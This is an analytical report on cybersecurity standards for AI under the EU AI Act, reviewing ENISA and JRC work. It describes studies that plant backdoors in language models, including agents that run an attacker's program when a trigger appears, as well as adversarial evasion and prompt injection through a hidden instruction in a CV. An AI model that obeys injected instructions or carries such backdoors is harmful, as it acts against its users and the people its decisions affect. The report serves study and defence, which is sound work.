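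Those documents need adapting as well. ISO/IEC project 26160, which ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* lists as under development, would add notes on AI to the Common Criteria and to the manual that evaluators use with them. This is the kind of guidance ENISA had in mind. But the project may also add a new class of security functions specific to AI, which suggests that the maintainers of the Common Criteria are unsure whether explaining the existing functions will be enough.

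A difference of purpose is harder to deal with. The Joint Research Centre's 2024 policy brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, points out that existing international standards on AI tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses the AI. The AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. An attack on a recruitment system, for example, might do the employer little harm but exclude hundreds of applicants from jobs. A company that manages only its own risks might reasonably accept this risk. Guidance could advise it to consider the applicants as well, but that would add a new aim to the standard rather than explain how to pursue the existing one.

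### Limits that undercut the premise

Bezombes and colleagues say, without elaborating, that the opacity of some models may hinder the use of good practice in software quality assurance. When a conventional program gives a wrong answer, an engineer can usually trace the error to particular lines of code, correct them and run the tests again. A neural network has no line of code that specifies how to recognise a pedestrian. Its behaviour depends on a vast number of parameters that nobody chose individually, so retraining it to correct one error may introduce others.

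Machine learning models also make errors even when they work as intended. A model that misses fewer cases usually raises more false alarms, and no realistic amount of training removes both kinds of mistake. These models also accept an enormous range of inputs, which makes exhaustive testing difficult, and a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. Unlike a program that adds two numbers incorrectly, a model that misreads one image in a hundred may be working as expected. A security team therefore can't treat a wrong answer by itself as a sign of trouble, and it may miss an attack whose effects look like ordinary errors.

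These are arguably differences of degree. No one can test a large conventional program on every possible input either, and Bezombes and colleagues concede that rule-based systems designed by people also make mistakes. Standards deal with imperfect software by requiring a sound development process and evidence from tests, and a committee could require the same for machine learning. But it would have to specify which tests to run and what results are good enough. Bezombes and colleagues find that existing standards do not fully reflect the features of machine learning, especially in their metrics and testing procedures.

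The shortage of mature defences is more serious, because committees can only write guidance on using methods that already exist. Bezombes and colleagues accept that in some areas committees can neither adapt old standards nor fully define new ones. They list adversarial examples, ways of measuring and certifying resistance to them, and some aspects of data poisoning as subjects of active research. As in 2021, the results of different studies were often not comparable. A committee can still publish a first version, as ISO and IEC did in 2021 with a technical report on the robustness of neural networks, but it will probably have to keep revising it.

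The report's main example is continuous learning, in which a system keeps training itself on data it receives in use. An attacker can then poison the model by supplying data, and the operator has great difficulty checking that data in real time. According to the report, the operator of a high-risk system would have to validate the data, monitor the component and reassess the risks continuously, and might even need continuous certification. The report describes all this as feasible in principle but still a matter for research. It also notes that nobody has settled how often a system must retrain to count as learning continuously, so a standard could not easily specify which systems its rules cover.

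These limits show how the premise that "AI is software" can mislead, even though it is true. A model is a file that runs on a computer, and the usual rules about access, backups and updates apply to it. But no programmer wrote what the model has learned to do, and there is often no specification to check it against. This may be why ENISA's 2021 annex relied on research papers for ways to make a model resist evasion. The 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre also starts from "the software nature of AI" but gives general standards a smaller role. It suggests that controls from the ISO/IEC 27000 family may be most relevant to the infrastructure underneath an AI system, and concludes that new standards need to cover poisoning, evasion and confidentiality attacks specifically.

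### The Joint Research Centre's reading of the requirement

The Joint Research Centre's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, published in September 2023, six months after ENISA's report, sets out guiding principles for complying with the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the draft Act. They offer providers a way to comply even if some attacks on models have no reliable defence.

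The first principle is that the requirement applies to the AI system as a whole and not directly to its components. A model is an essential component, but not a system on its own. The provider should therefore assess the security risks, taking the whole system's design into account, and then reduce those it finds. This work has to continue throughout the system's life, and it should combine proven cybersecurity practice with controls specific to AI. Since methods for securing models have limits, the provider may rely on measures elsewhere in the system, as long as these deal with the risks effectively.

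Suppose a model that screens X-rays misreads any image containing a certain faint pattern, and its maker cannot remove this weakness through training. The hospital can accept images only from its own scanners, verify that nobody has altered them in transit, and have a radiologist look at each one. An attacker would have to get past all three safeguards, so the system might comply even though the model remains easy to fool. The safeguards can still fail, for example if a radiologist who has learned to trust the model overlooks its mistakes.

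At an automated border gate, any traveller can present a face to the camera, so the operator cannot restrict inputs to trusted sources. Having an officer check every face would defeat the purpose of the gate. The Joint Research Centre acknowledges that measures outside the model will not always be enough, and concludes that compliance may not be feasible for some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies.

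ENISA's report takes a first step towards the same approach by recommending guidance on defences at several levels, including the infrastructure around the AI system. It gives the example of a self-driving car that a supervising system switches off when conditions look abnormal. Bezombes and colleagues also point out that adding a component changes the security risks, which can be easy to miss when defences are described as layers. In their example, an attacker who learned to imitate abnormal conditions could stop cars at will.

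The two analyses differ mainly in how they treat a missing defence. ENISA sees a gap in standards, which might also become a gap in support for the AI Act, "depending on how conformity assessment will be organised". The Joint Research Centre treats the missing defence as a risk, and the provider must either deal with it in some other way or keep the system off the market. Under this approach, general security standards are more useful than ENISA's argument alone would suggest, because measures such as access control can make up for a weak model. But a provider also cannot excuse an insecure system by saying that the technology is immature.

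The wording of Article 15 supports this reading, though not conclusively. It requires the system to be resilient, but also requires measures against particular attacks on the model, where appropriate. An assessor could conclude that a provider should try to strengthen the model itself before relying on the safeguards around it.

### Gaps and recommendations

Bezombes and colleagues end with a short list of gaps. Three concern AI security in general:

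- In practice, hardly anyone traces data and AI components throughout their lives, although several standards or drafts deal with the subject.
- Existing standards do not fully reflect the features of machine learning, especially in metrics and testing.
- Some technologies are not mature enough to standardise.

Two more gaps concern the AI Act. No standard adequately described the competence that organisations and their staff need to audit, certify and test AI systems, including their cybersecurity. The technology for countering data poisoning and adversarial examples, two kinds of attack that the draft Act named, was not yet mature.

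The report's eight recommendations fall into three groups:

| Group | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| All organisations | 1. Use the same AI terminology for cybersecurity, including names for trustworthiness characteristics and types of attack. |
| Standards bodies | 2. Write technical guidance on applying software-security standards to AI, and monitor areas where the technology is not ready. |
| | 3. Reflect the features of machine learning in standards, along with the traceability of data and components. |
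| | 4. Set up liaison between cybersecurity committees and AI committees. |
| Preparation for the AI Act | 5. Base security requirements on an analysis of each system and, where needed, on sector-specific standards that build on general ones. |
| | 6. Fund research where technology holds standards back, make researchers aware of standardisation, and promote benchmarks. |
| | 7. Support standards for the tools and competence of those who assess conformity. |
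| | 8. Keep the AI Act consistent with other EU laws on cybersecurity. |

The report's own table of the draft Act's requirements shows why the first recommendation, on terminology, matters. The table includes resistance to malicious actions under "robustness", while the final Act puts it under cybersecurity. Two committees could therefore each write a sound standard on robustness but address different problems. Bezombes and colleagues nevertheless decline to say which body should take the lead on terminology.

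The third group of recommendations has a stated purpose but is not addressed to anyone. Some of them clearly need public money or a decision by legislators, but ENISA does not say who should provide the funds or by when. None of the eight recommendations identifies a clause for a committee to amend.

The second recommendation follows most directly from the argument about software, but, as the Joint Research Centre explained in 2024, documents that contain only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity. A standard must set requirements that an assessor can check. A guide to using ISO/IEC 27002 for machine learning might help engineers a great deal, but a provider who followed it would still have to show by other means that the system complied with Article 15. ETSI has since published a technical report of this kind, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Critical Security Controls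 for Effective Cyber Defence* (2025), which adapts a general list of security controls for the AI sector.

The fifth recommendation raises the question of how a standard can set requirements if the right measures differ between systems. Bezombes and colleagues leave open how far assessors can rely on general AI standards rather than separate ones for each sector. According to the 2024 brief, a standard can require each provider to assess the security risks and plan how to reduce them, even if it cannot prescribe the same measures for every system. It can also set security objectives, mainly for the system as a whole, and specify how to verify them by testing.

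The standards bodies have since taken up some of the other suggestions. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Act mapping and gap analysis* (2025) compares its work programme with the final Act. The draft European standard prEN 18282 comes from a working group within JTC 21 that iTeh Standards lists as "Joint standardization on Cybersecurity for AI systems".

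## Data poisoning and the tracing of data

Data poisoning is a good test of ENISA's argument about software because Bezombes and colleagues themselves use it as an example of a familiar problem, data manipulation, under a new name. How much existing standards help depends on when the data is manipulated and how much manipulation the attack requires.

### How poisoning works

A model learns the patterns in its training data, so an attacker who changes the data can change the model's behaviour without touching its code. One way, which works only in supervised learning, is to alter the labels. In an example from ENISA's 2021 report, the attacker labels many pictures of dogs as cats, and the model learns to classify dogs as cats.

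To alter labels, an attacker needs access to the dataset or to the people who label it. Inserting new samples can take much less access, because if a developer gathers training data from the web, the attacker only has to publish something where the developer's software will find it.

Either method can make the model worse or plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that takes effect only when a certain trigger appears in the input. A poisoned X-ray model might classify every ordinary image correctly but label an image "healthy" whenever a small mark appears in one corner. Testing reveals a loss of performance but usually misses a backdoor, because the developer has no reason to put the mark in the test images.

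An attacker can also tamper with a pre-trained model that other companies download and adapt, either by changing its parameters or by poisoning the data its maker trains it on.

### Dilution and loss of performance

One of ENISA's controls against poisoning is to enlarge the training set, so that the poisoned samples make up a smaller share of it. ENISA warns that the added data must come from reliable sources, and that the control works better against attacks meant to reduce performance than against backdoors, a distinction that later experiments support.

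Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the loss of general performance. They trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so a lower figure is better. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

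Δ ≈ C · ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. These constants vary with the model's size and the length of training. The damage shrinks as the poisoned share shrinks, so dilution helps against this kind of attack. If a were 1, for example, halving the share would halve the damage.

### How few samples a backdoor needs

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published what was then the largest experiment on poisoned pre-training. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and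 several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). These documents were meant to create a backdoor, so that the model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The larger models trained on proportionally more text, so a fixed number of poisoned documents made up a smaller share of their data. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, when a rise of 50 already means noticeably degraded text. Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and again the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share.

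They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training that adapts a model to a task. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

These results are limited because gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the training that turns a raw model into a product. A second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text. When Anthropic announced the study, it said the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

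A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour and tracked it through all of training. They built agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's program whenever a file path in the request contained a certain company's name. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pre-training corpus and used only clean data in all later training.

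The backdoor survived, and in the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command for 92.7% of the test requests. The figure was 51.9% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion. The poisoned models never produced the command on a standard set of ordinary command-line tasks, and they scored within a point of clean models on general benchmarks. A company that downloaded such a model and ran the usual capability tests would see nothing unusual.

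This attack used far more than 250 documents, since a share of 0.1% corresponds to roughly 500,000. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with a different trigger, a rare string of characters hidden in the text the agent reads. With 2,500 documents, the attack worked on 1.4% of requests, compared with 20.0% at the full rate. That is ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment, with a much weaker result, so the figure of 250 doesn't carry over to every behaviour. The experiment doesn't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents mattered, because the corpus stayed the same size and both fell together. Each of the lower rates was also tested in only one training run.

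Other evidence suggests that later training can remove much of the effect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tried to make models favour one brand over a competitor. With 0.1% poisoned text, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the attacker's brand in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to less than three. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. The two studies differ in the target behaviour, the wording of the poison and the later training, so it is hard to say which explains the conflicting results.

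Even with these uncertainties, a control based only on dilution is a weak defence against backdoors. If a standard allowed at most 0.01% of the training data to come from doubtful sources, the largest model in the 2025 study could still be trained on about 15,000 doubtful documents of the size the researchers used. That is about sixty times as many as the attack needed. Adding more data from the open web may also increase the amount of poisoned data, since it gives an attacker more places to put it.

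ENISA's other controls do not depend in the same way on the share of data that is poisoned. They include removing suspicious samples before training and checking the finished model, for which ENISA suggests a technique called STRIP. The tester alters an input in many ways and checks whether the model's answer changes. The answers should vary for an ordinary input but tend to stay the same if the input contains a trigger. However, ENISA suggests this check for models that sort inputs into categories, and an agent that writes commands has no short list of categories to compare.

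### Testing the data-manipulation argument on data from the web

Bezombes and colleagues claim only that standards on data manipulation can deal with poisoning "at least to some extent". They consider ISO 9001 relevant because it helps organisations manage data quality, while security standards contribute access control and protection against unauthorised changes. They also recommend tools which prove that nobody has manipulated data "between source and sink", that is, between its origin and its use, although such tools do not show whether the data was sound at the source.

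Publishers of datasets of captioned pictures from the web often distribute only a list of web addresses and captions, because storing the pictures would be expensive or raise privacy and copyright problems. Each company that trains an image classifier on such a dataset then downloads the pictures itself, perhaps years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that some of the domains expire in the meantime, and anyone can buy them and put different pictures at the same addresses. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large datasets. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of any of the ten datasets they examined, and 0.79% of the most exposed.

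An ordinary integrity check stops this attack. The publisher calculates a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and the developer discards any picture whose hash no longer matches. After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the publishers of six datasets provided such hashes. ENISA's argument fits this case well, because the defence is much older than machine learning and a developer who looked up "data manipulation" would find it.

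However, a strict check would also discard pictures that had changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. Of 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, and many of the others may be harmless. Publishing hashes also helps only if people check them. Two older datasets of faces already had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them.

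A hash doesn't help if the content was already poisoned when the publisher calculated the hash. This can happen with Wikipedia, whose regular snapshots many developers use as training data. The snapshots copy articles in a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when a given article would be copied. An attacker could edit the article just before then, and the snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer removed it an hour later. Without editing any articles, the researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, though their estimate doesn't account for obstacles such as blocked accounts. They suggest copying articles in random order, or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to review them.

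Attackers could also poison training data through public comments. Graf and colleagues examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In their simulation, about 72% of poisoned comments on those pages survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that one open project uses to select good training text. Multiplying the three figures gives a chance of about 0.13% that poison aimed at a random page ends up in the training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents, which automated software could do. The estimate comes from a single set of filters, and some websites may block automated comments in ways the researchers could not see.

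The two usual safeguards cover these cases unevenly:

| Manipulation | Access control at the company | Hash check |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder alters pictures in the company's storage | Can prevent it | Detects it |
| The new owner of an expired domain swaps a listed picture | No effect | Detects it |
| Someone edits a Wikipedia article just before the snapshot | No effect | Passes the altered text |
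| Someone posts a poisoned comment before the page is copied | No effect | Passes the page with the comment |

In the last two cases nobody breaks into anything, because the website lets the public write on it and the developer receives an accurate copy of what they wrote. General standards can still require a company to judge its sources, and ENISA's 2021 controls include assessing how trustworthy those sources are, looking for anomalies and using labels only from trusted people. But the company also needs a way to recognise a poisoned sample. The filters that Graf and colleagues tested removed poisoned comments only slightly more often than ordinary ones. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the most effective poison was ordinary technical prose that stated the trigger and the command as a fact, which leaves a filter little to detect.

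ENISA's classification is therefore correct but covers less than it seems to. Guidance that linked "poisoning" to "data manipulation" would point engineers to useful measures against tampering after collection. For data poisoned earlier, it would point them to a requirement to check data quality but give them no reliable test.

### What traceability adds

A company that cannot recognise every poisoned sample can at least record where its data came from. Traceability and lineage mean recording the origin of data and model components and every change made to them. For each picture in the example, the company might record the web address, the date of download, the hash, the source of the caption and any editing. If it later learned that a domain had changed owners in March, it could find every picture it had downloaded from there since, remove them and retrain any models trained on them, even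 without knowing which pictures were poisoned.

Bezombes and colleagues describe the gap in traceability in two ways. In their summary, they write that existing standards "seem not to address" the traceability and lineage of data and AI components. In their conclusions, they call the problem "largely unaddressed in practice", despite good coverage in standards or drafts, of which they name ISO/IEC 42001 and the ISO/IEC 5259 series. The difference matters because committees must write the standards if they are missing. If companies are ignoring standards that already exist, another one will not help much, and pressure has to come from customers, auditors or the law.

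Timing explains part of the inconsistency. Both examples were still drafts in March 2023, so a company looking for a published standard would not have found them. In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for organisations that develop or use AI. Its annex includes controls on acquiring data, checking its quality and preparing it. One control calls for a documented process for recording the provenance of data throughout the life of the data and the AI system. An organisation may leave out a control if it can justify doing so.

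The first four parts of ISO/IEC 5259 followed in 2024. They cover terminology, measures of data quality, requirements for managing quality, and a process for preparing data for machine learning. Traceability is one of the characteristics the series proposes to measure.

On paper, the conclusions of the 2023 report have held up better than its summary. But ISO/IEC 42001 has the same limit as ISO/IEC 27001, since a certificate shows that a company has a process for recording provenance, not that the records for a particular system are detailed enough to use. Data quality is also a different aim from security, because a dataset can be complete, up to date and representative and still contain 250 documents that plant a backdoor. Neither standard was written to support Article 15, unlike prEN 18282, which covers both data and model poisoning.

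Records are also more useful when they are detailed. "Downloaded from Common Crawl" may be accurate, but it doesn't help anyone find a poisoned comment. Graf and colleagues suggest removing visitors' comments from a page or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of the same page over time to find what was added. A company can apply these measures to data it already holds only if it knows which page each text came from. This is harder with pre-trained models, because the company that adapts a model depends on its maker for the records and may receive none.

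Hu and colleagues argue that developers should treat the origin of pre-training data as part of an agent's security. They accept that nobody can guarantee clean data. They consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, for example by restricting its permissions or asking a person to confirm risky actions. This fits the Joint Research Centre's view that safeguards elsewhere in the system can make up for a weak model.

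### Why continuous learning makes checking harder

Most of these measures depend on data collection ending at some point, so that someone can examine the data, train the model and test it before release. Collection never ends for a system that learns continuously from the data it receives in use.

A spam filter might retrain itself every night on messages its users have marked "not spam". An attacker with a few accounts can send messages to those accounts and mark them "not spam", supplying both the training data and the labels. Because the data keeps changing, there is no finished dataset to hash. A test for backdoors applies only to the version tested, which is replaced overnight. ENISA recommends repeating its check for poisoned models regularly after release, and for this filter the check would have to be done every night.

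The finding that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share makes gradual attacks more worrying. An attacker could add a few samples a day, too few to stand out in any one batch. This is an inference, since none of the experiments tested a system that learns in use. Clean data arriving in the same stream could also counteract the attack, as clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted.

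An operator can manage the problem more easily by slowing the system down. The remedy proposed for Wikipedia, holding back new material until someone has had time to review it, would work here too. The operator could collect messages for a week, check them, train a new version of the filter and compare it with the old one before switching over. If the operator kept a record of which messages went into which version, it could return to an earlier one after discovering an attack. However, the filter would react a week late to new kinds of spam, and it is debatable whether a system updated weekly still learns continuously.

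## Inputs that mislead a model: adversarial examples and prompt injection

An attacker can mislead a trained model through its inputs even if its training data is clean. ENISA compares this attack, called evasion, to an optical illusion for the algorithm, and gives the example of images projected onto a house that make a self-driving car brake suddenly. It is harder to argue that software security carries over to AI for evasion than for poisoning, because an attacker who tampers with stored data breaks a rule that general standards already cover, while an attacker can put something misleading in front of a camera without breaking such a rule.

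### How small changes add up

Researchers usually treat evasion as an optimisation problem. Let x be the input, y the right answer, f the model and L a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker looks for the change δ that does the most harm within a limit ε:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every input value i

For a picture, x is a list of brightness values and ε is the most that any of them may change. The limit is meant to keep the correct answer the same. Without it, the attacker could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat, and the answer "cat" would be correct.

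Suppose a camera produces 1,000 brightness values between 0 and 1. A simple classifier multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and reports a pedestrian if the total is above zero. One picture scores 0.3. An attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by 0.05 and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 0.5, to −0.2, so the classifier no longer reports a pedestrian.

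Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.016 (0.0005 × √1,000), roughly thirty times less than the attack, because most of the changes would cancel out. A developer who tests a model with random noise therefore learns almost nothing about how it would cope with an attacker.

Neural networks often behave almost linearly over small changes to their input. An attacker who has the model can calculate its gradient, which shows how the error changes with each input value, and then shift every value slightly in the direction that increases the error. Attackers without access to the model can train a substitute on similar data, craft adversarial examples against it and try them on the real target, where many of them also work.

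### The record of ENISA's defences

ENISA lists several techniques that are supposed to make a model harder to mislead. By 2021, researchers had defeated most of them with adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence. ENISA cites some of the papers that report these attacks.

Defensive distillation is the clearest example of a failed defence. The developer trains a neural network and then trains a copy to reproduce the original's probabilities. The copy's output barely changes when its input changes slightly, so an attacker who calculates its gradient gets values near zero and cannot tell how to alter the input. At first this cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then based their attacks on the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities, and succeeded every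 time. ENISA cites their paper as evidence that evasion is a threat, but still offers distillation as an example of a more resilient design.

Detectors did no better. ENISA gives two sources for its detector subnetwork, one of which is a 2017 paper by Metzen and colleagues. In the same year, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors, including that one, and evaded them all (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*). An attacker who knows about a detector can treat it as part of the model and search for a change to the input that fools both. ENISA lists Carlini and Wagner's study only as a source on resilient design and differential privacy, so a reader who looks up detectors will not find it.

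Modifying inputs at random failed as well. In a paper that ENISA cites for this control, Xie and colleagues resized each picture by a random amount and padded it at random, so that an attacker could not know exactly what the model would receive. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reduced the defended model's accuracy to zero by looking for changes that worked on average over many random versions of a picture.

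Gradient masking, which ENISA suggests as a way to limit the information a model reveals, hides the gradient without removing the weakness. If the pedestrian classifier reported only "yes" or "no", an attacker could not easily work out its weights by making tiny changes to the input, but the harmful change of 0.05 would still shift the score by 0.5. An attacker can find such a change with a substitute model, as Papernot and colleagues showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), also on ENISA's list.

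Adversarial training has held up best. At each step the developer attacks the current model, adds the right answers to the altered inputs and trains on them:

choose the parameters θ that minimise the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem described earlier, which the developer now solves thousands of times during training. This takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. It also protects the model mainly against changes of the kind and size used in training. ENISA's sources for this control include the 2021 paper *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*.

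ENISA warns about attackers who adapt but does not name the controls they can bypass. The annex lists defeated techniques, such as distillation, alongside adversarial training without distinguishing between them. An engineer could choose distillation from the list, cite ENISA in the security documentation and have almost no protection against an attacker who knows the published research.

### Results on a standard benchmark

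RobustBench is a public leaderboard for models designed to resist evasion. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as "ship" and "frog". The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%. The leaderboard measures robustness with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that the tester does not have to tune. A model gets credit for a photograph only if it classifies it correctly under all four. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool for this benchmark and reports that researchers have run it on more than 50 models.

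*Auto-ART* (2026), which presents software for testing robustness, uses ten models from this leaderboard. Under attack, the weakest classifies 43.21% of the pictures correctly and the strongest, from 2023, 70.69%. The errors may include pictures the models would have misclassified without an attack. *Auto-ART* describes the strongest model as state of the art, but Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues had reached about 74% by 2024. Ordinary classifiers get nearly all the pictures right when the pictures have not been tampered with.

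Bartoldson and colleagues also showed adversarially altered pictures to people, whose accuracy levelled off at around 90%. Some of the changes, though within the permitted limit, made the tiny pictures ambiguous. The benchmark's assumption that such changes leave the correct answer the same is therefore only approximately true, and a standard that required 100% accuracy would set a level that people cannot reach either.

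A robust model is also less accurate on ordinary pictures than the same design after ordinary training. RobustBench gives each robust model's accuracy with and without an attack, but a buyer would also need the ordinarily trained model's accuracy to see how much was lost. *VanillaBench* (2026) makes this comparison for 98 models published between 2018 and 2024 for the CIFAR-10 test, and for smaller groups on three other tests.

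ENISA's complaint about the lack of standardised evaluation was already a little out of date in 2021 for small changes to small images. RobustBench existed by then, and ENISA cites the paper that introduced AutoAttack, although ENISA's annexes do not connect that paper to any threat or control. The complaint was fair for most other uses of machine learning. For example, more than twenty of ENISA's references deal with malware, where an attacker may add a great deal of harmless code to a program as long as it still runs, so a limit on how far each value may change is of little use.

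### Why standards could not yet close the gap

Committees could not simply turn this research into requirements, partly because defences were immature. They also faced measurement problems that would remain even with better defences.

A figure for robustness means little unless the supplier also states what the attacker was allowed to do. If one supplier claims 80% accuracy against changes of up to 2 steps in each colour value, and another claims 65% against changes of up to 8, nobody can tell from these figures which product is safer. Even RobustBench sets the limit at 8 steps for the CIFAR-10 image collection but 4 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs. Bezombes and colleagues describe the field as full of "specialised approaches that work under specialised conditions".

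How a change is measured matters as well as its size. A limit on the change to each value allows a faint pattern across the whole picture, while a limit on the sum of all the changes allows a few pixels to change a lot, as with a sticker on a road sign. *Auto-ART* tests models with three such measures, because a model that does well on one may fail on another. None of them describes ENISA's example of an image projected onto a house very well, since the projection can be large and plainly visible, so a car with an excellent benchmark score could still brake for one.

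No tester can try every input. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and within the limit each can take up to 17 different values, so the number of permitted variants of a single picture is about 3,780 digits long. Testers have to search for harmful variants, and if they find none, the search may simply have been poor. Distillation and the ten detectors passed their first tests because the searches were poor.

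Bezombes and colleagues suggest that some ordinary measures of accuracy could help an operator notice an attack. For a system that looks for pedestrians, recall is the share of real pedestrians it finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. If the supplier has stated a recall of at least 95% and the operator measures 80%, something is wrong, possibly an attack. They point out that this works better against large-scale attacks than against specific ones. One misled camera on one evening would hardly change the average. To measure recall or precision, the operator also needs to know the right answers, which is easier in a test than on the road.

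The European committees started a project on AI trustworthiness partly because metrics were incomplete. Bezombes and colleagues also warn that the results of a security assessment may belong in standards on testing and human oversight, which a different committee writes. For example, an attack identified by the security team should become a test case for the developers.

### What ISO/IEC 24029 covers

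The ISO/IEC 24029 series comes closest to an international standard on this subject. It covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks to both attacks and accidental disturbances, such as a dirty lens. The first part, a technical report from 2021, surveys the available methods. Statistical methods measure performance on a sample of inputs, empirical methods rely on trials and expert judgement, and formal methods use mathematical proof.

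The second part covers the use of formal methods. It was a final draft when Bezombes and colleagues wrote their report. ISO and IEC published the second part later in 2023 and have since started work on a third, on statistical methods.

A formal proof covers every input at once, so there is no need to test them one by one. In the pedestrian classifier, changing each value by at most 0.05 can never move the score by more than 0.5, so a picture that scores 0.6 will stay above zero after any permitted change. For a deep neural network, the software has to follow the possible range of values through every layer, which can take too long or give a range too wide to prove anything.

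The proof also holds only for the pictures the developer has checked and the kind of change the developer has defined, so a proof about faint patterns does not cover stickers. The series helps engineers carry out an assessment properly, but it does not specify how robust a border gate or medical device has to be, which a regulator would want to know. A technical report cannot set requirements, and a methodology for proofs lets the developer choose what to prove. That may be right for a general standard, since a suitable threshold depends on the product, but an assessor then has to get the threshold from somewhere else.

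### Prompt injection

A language model usually receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions into that material, such as a web page, an email or a document, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a job applicant might hide a sentence in a CV telling the employer's AI system to rank them first. The attack is more serious when the model is an agent that can send messages, run programs or spend money.

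Like evasion, prompt injection works through the inputs of a finished model. In most other respects it is a poor fit for ENISA's definition of evasion, which requires "small perturbations" of an input that lead to a large change in the output.

| | Evasion, as ENISA defines it | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's change | A slight alteration of an existing input | Any amount of text, from a sentence to a whole page |
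| The model's error | It misreads the input | It reads the text correctly but obeys someone with no right to give instructions |
| How a tester recognises success | The answer differs from the right answer | The system does something its user did not ask for |
| Possible damage | A wrong decision | Anything the system has permission to do |

The CV could still count as evasion, since one added sentence greatly changes the ranking. The definition fails when the text alone does not show whether anything is wrong. "Please forward this to the accounts department" may be a reasonable request from a colleague or an attack by a stranger. Whether the model should comply depends on who wrote the sentence and what the user wants, which no limit on the size of a change can capture. The AI Act's phrase, inputs "designed to cause the model to make a mistake", is easier to apply because it does not require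 the change to be small.

ENISA files GPT-3 under classification, which helps explain the omission. It defines classification as predicting the class of given data points, and its list of algorithms also records that GPT-3 gives the probability of its answers. The category is defensible in a narrow sense, because a language model chooses each next word, or piece of a word, from a fixed list and gives every option a probability. But a thousand words of output are the result of a long series of these choices, and together they may form an email or a computer program. ENISA's list puts WaveNet, which generates sound, under unsupervised learning instead, with the label "NLP task".

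Listing GPT-3 as a classifier suggests the wrong defences. Withholding the probability of an answer, one of ENISA's controls, may slow down an attacker who is studying an image classifier, but it does not stop a language model from following instructions injected into its input. ENISA's omission is partly excusable because the term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022, nine months after the report. The same omission is less excusable in Bezombes and colleagues, who repeated the 2021 definition of evasion almost word for word in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT became available. Their table of attacks has no entry for injected instructions.

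### How often attacks on agents succeed

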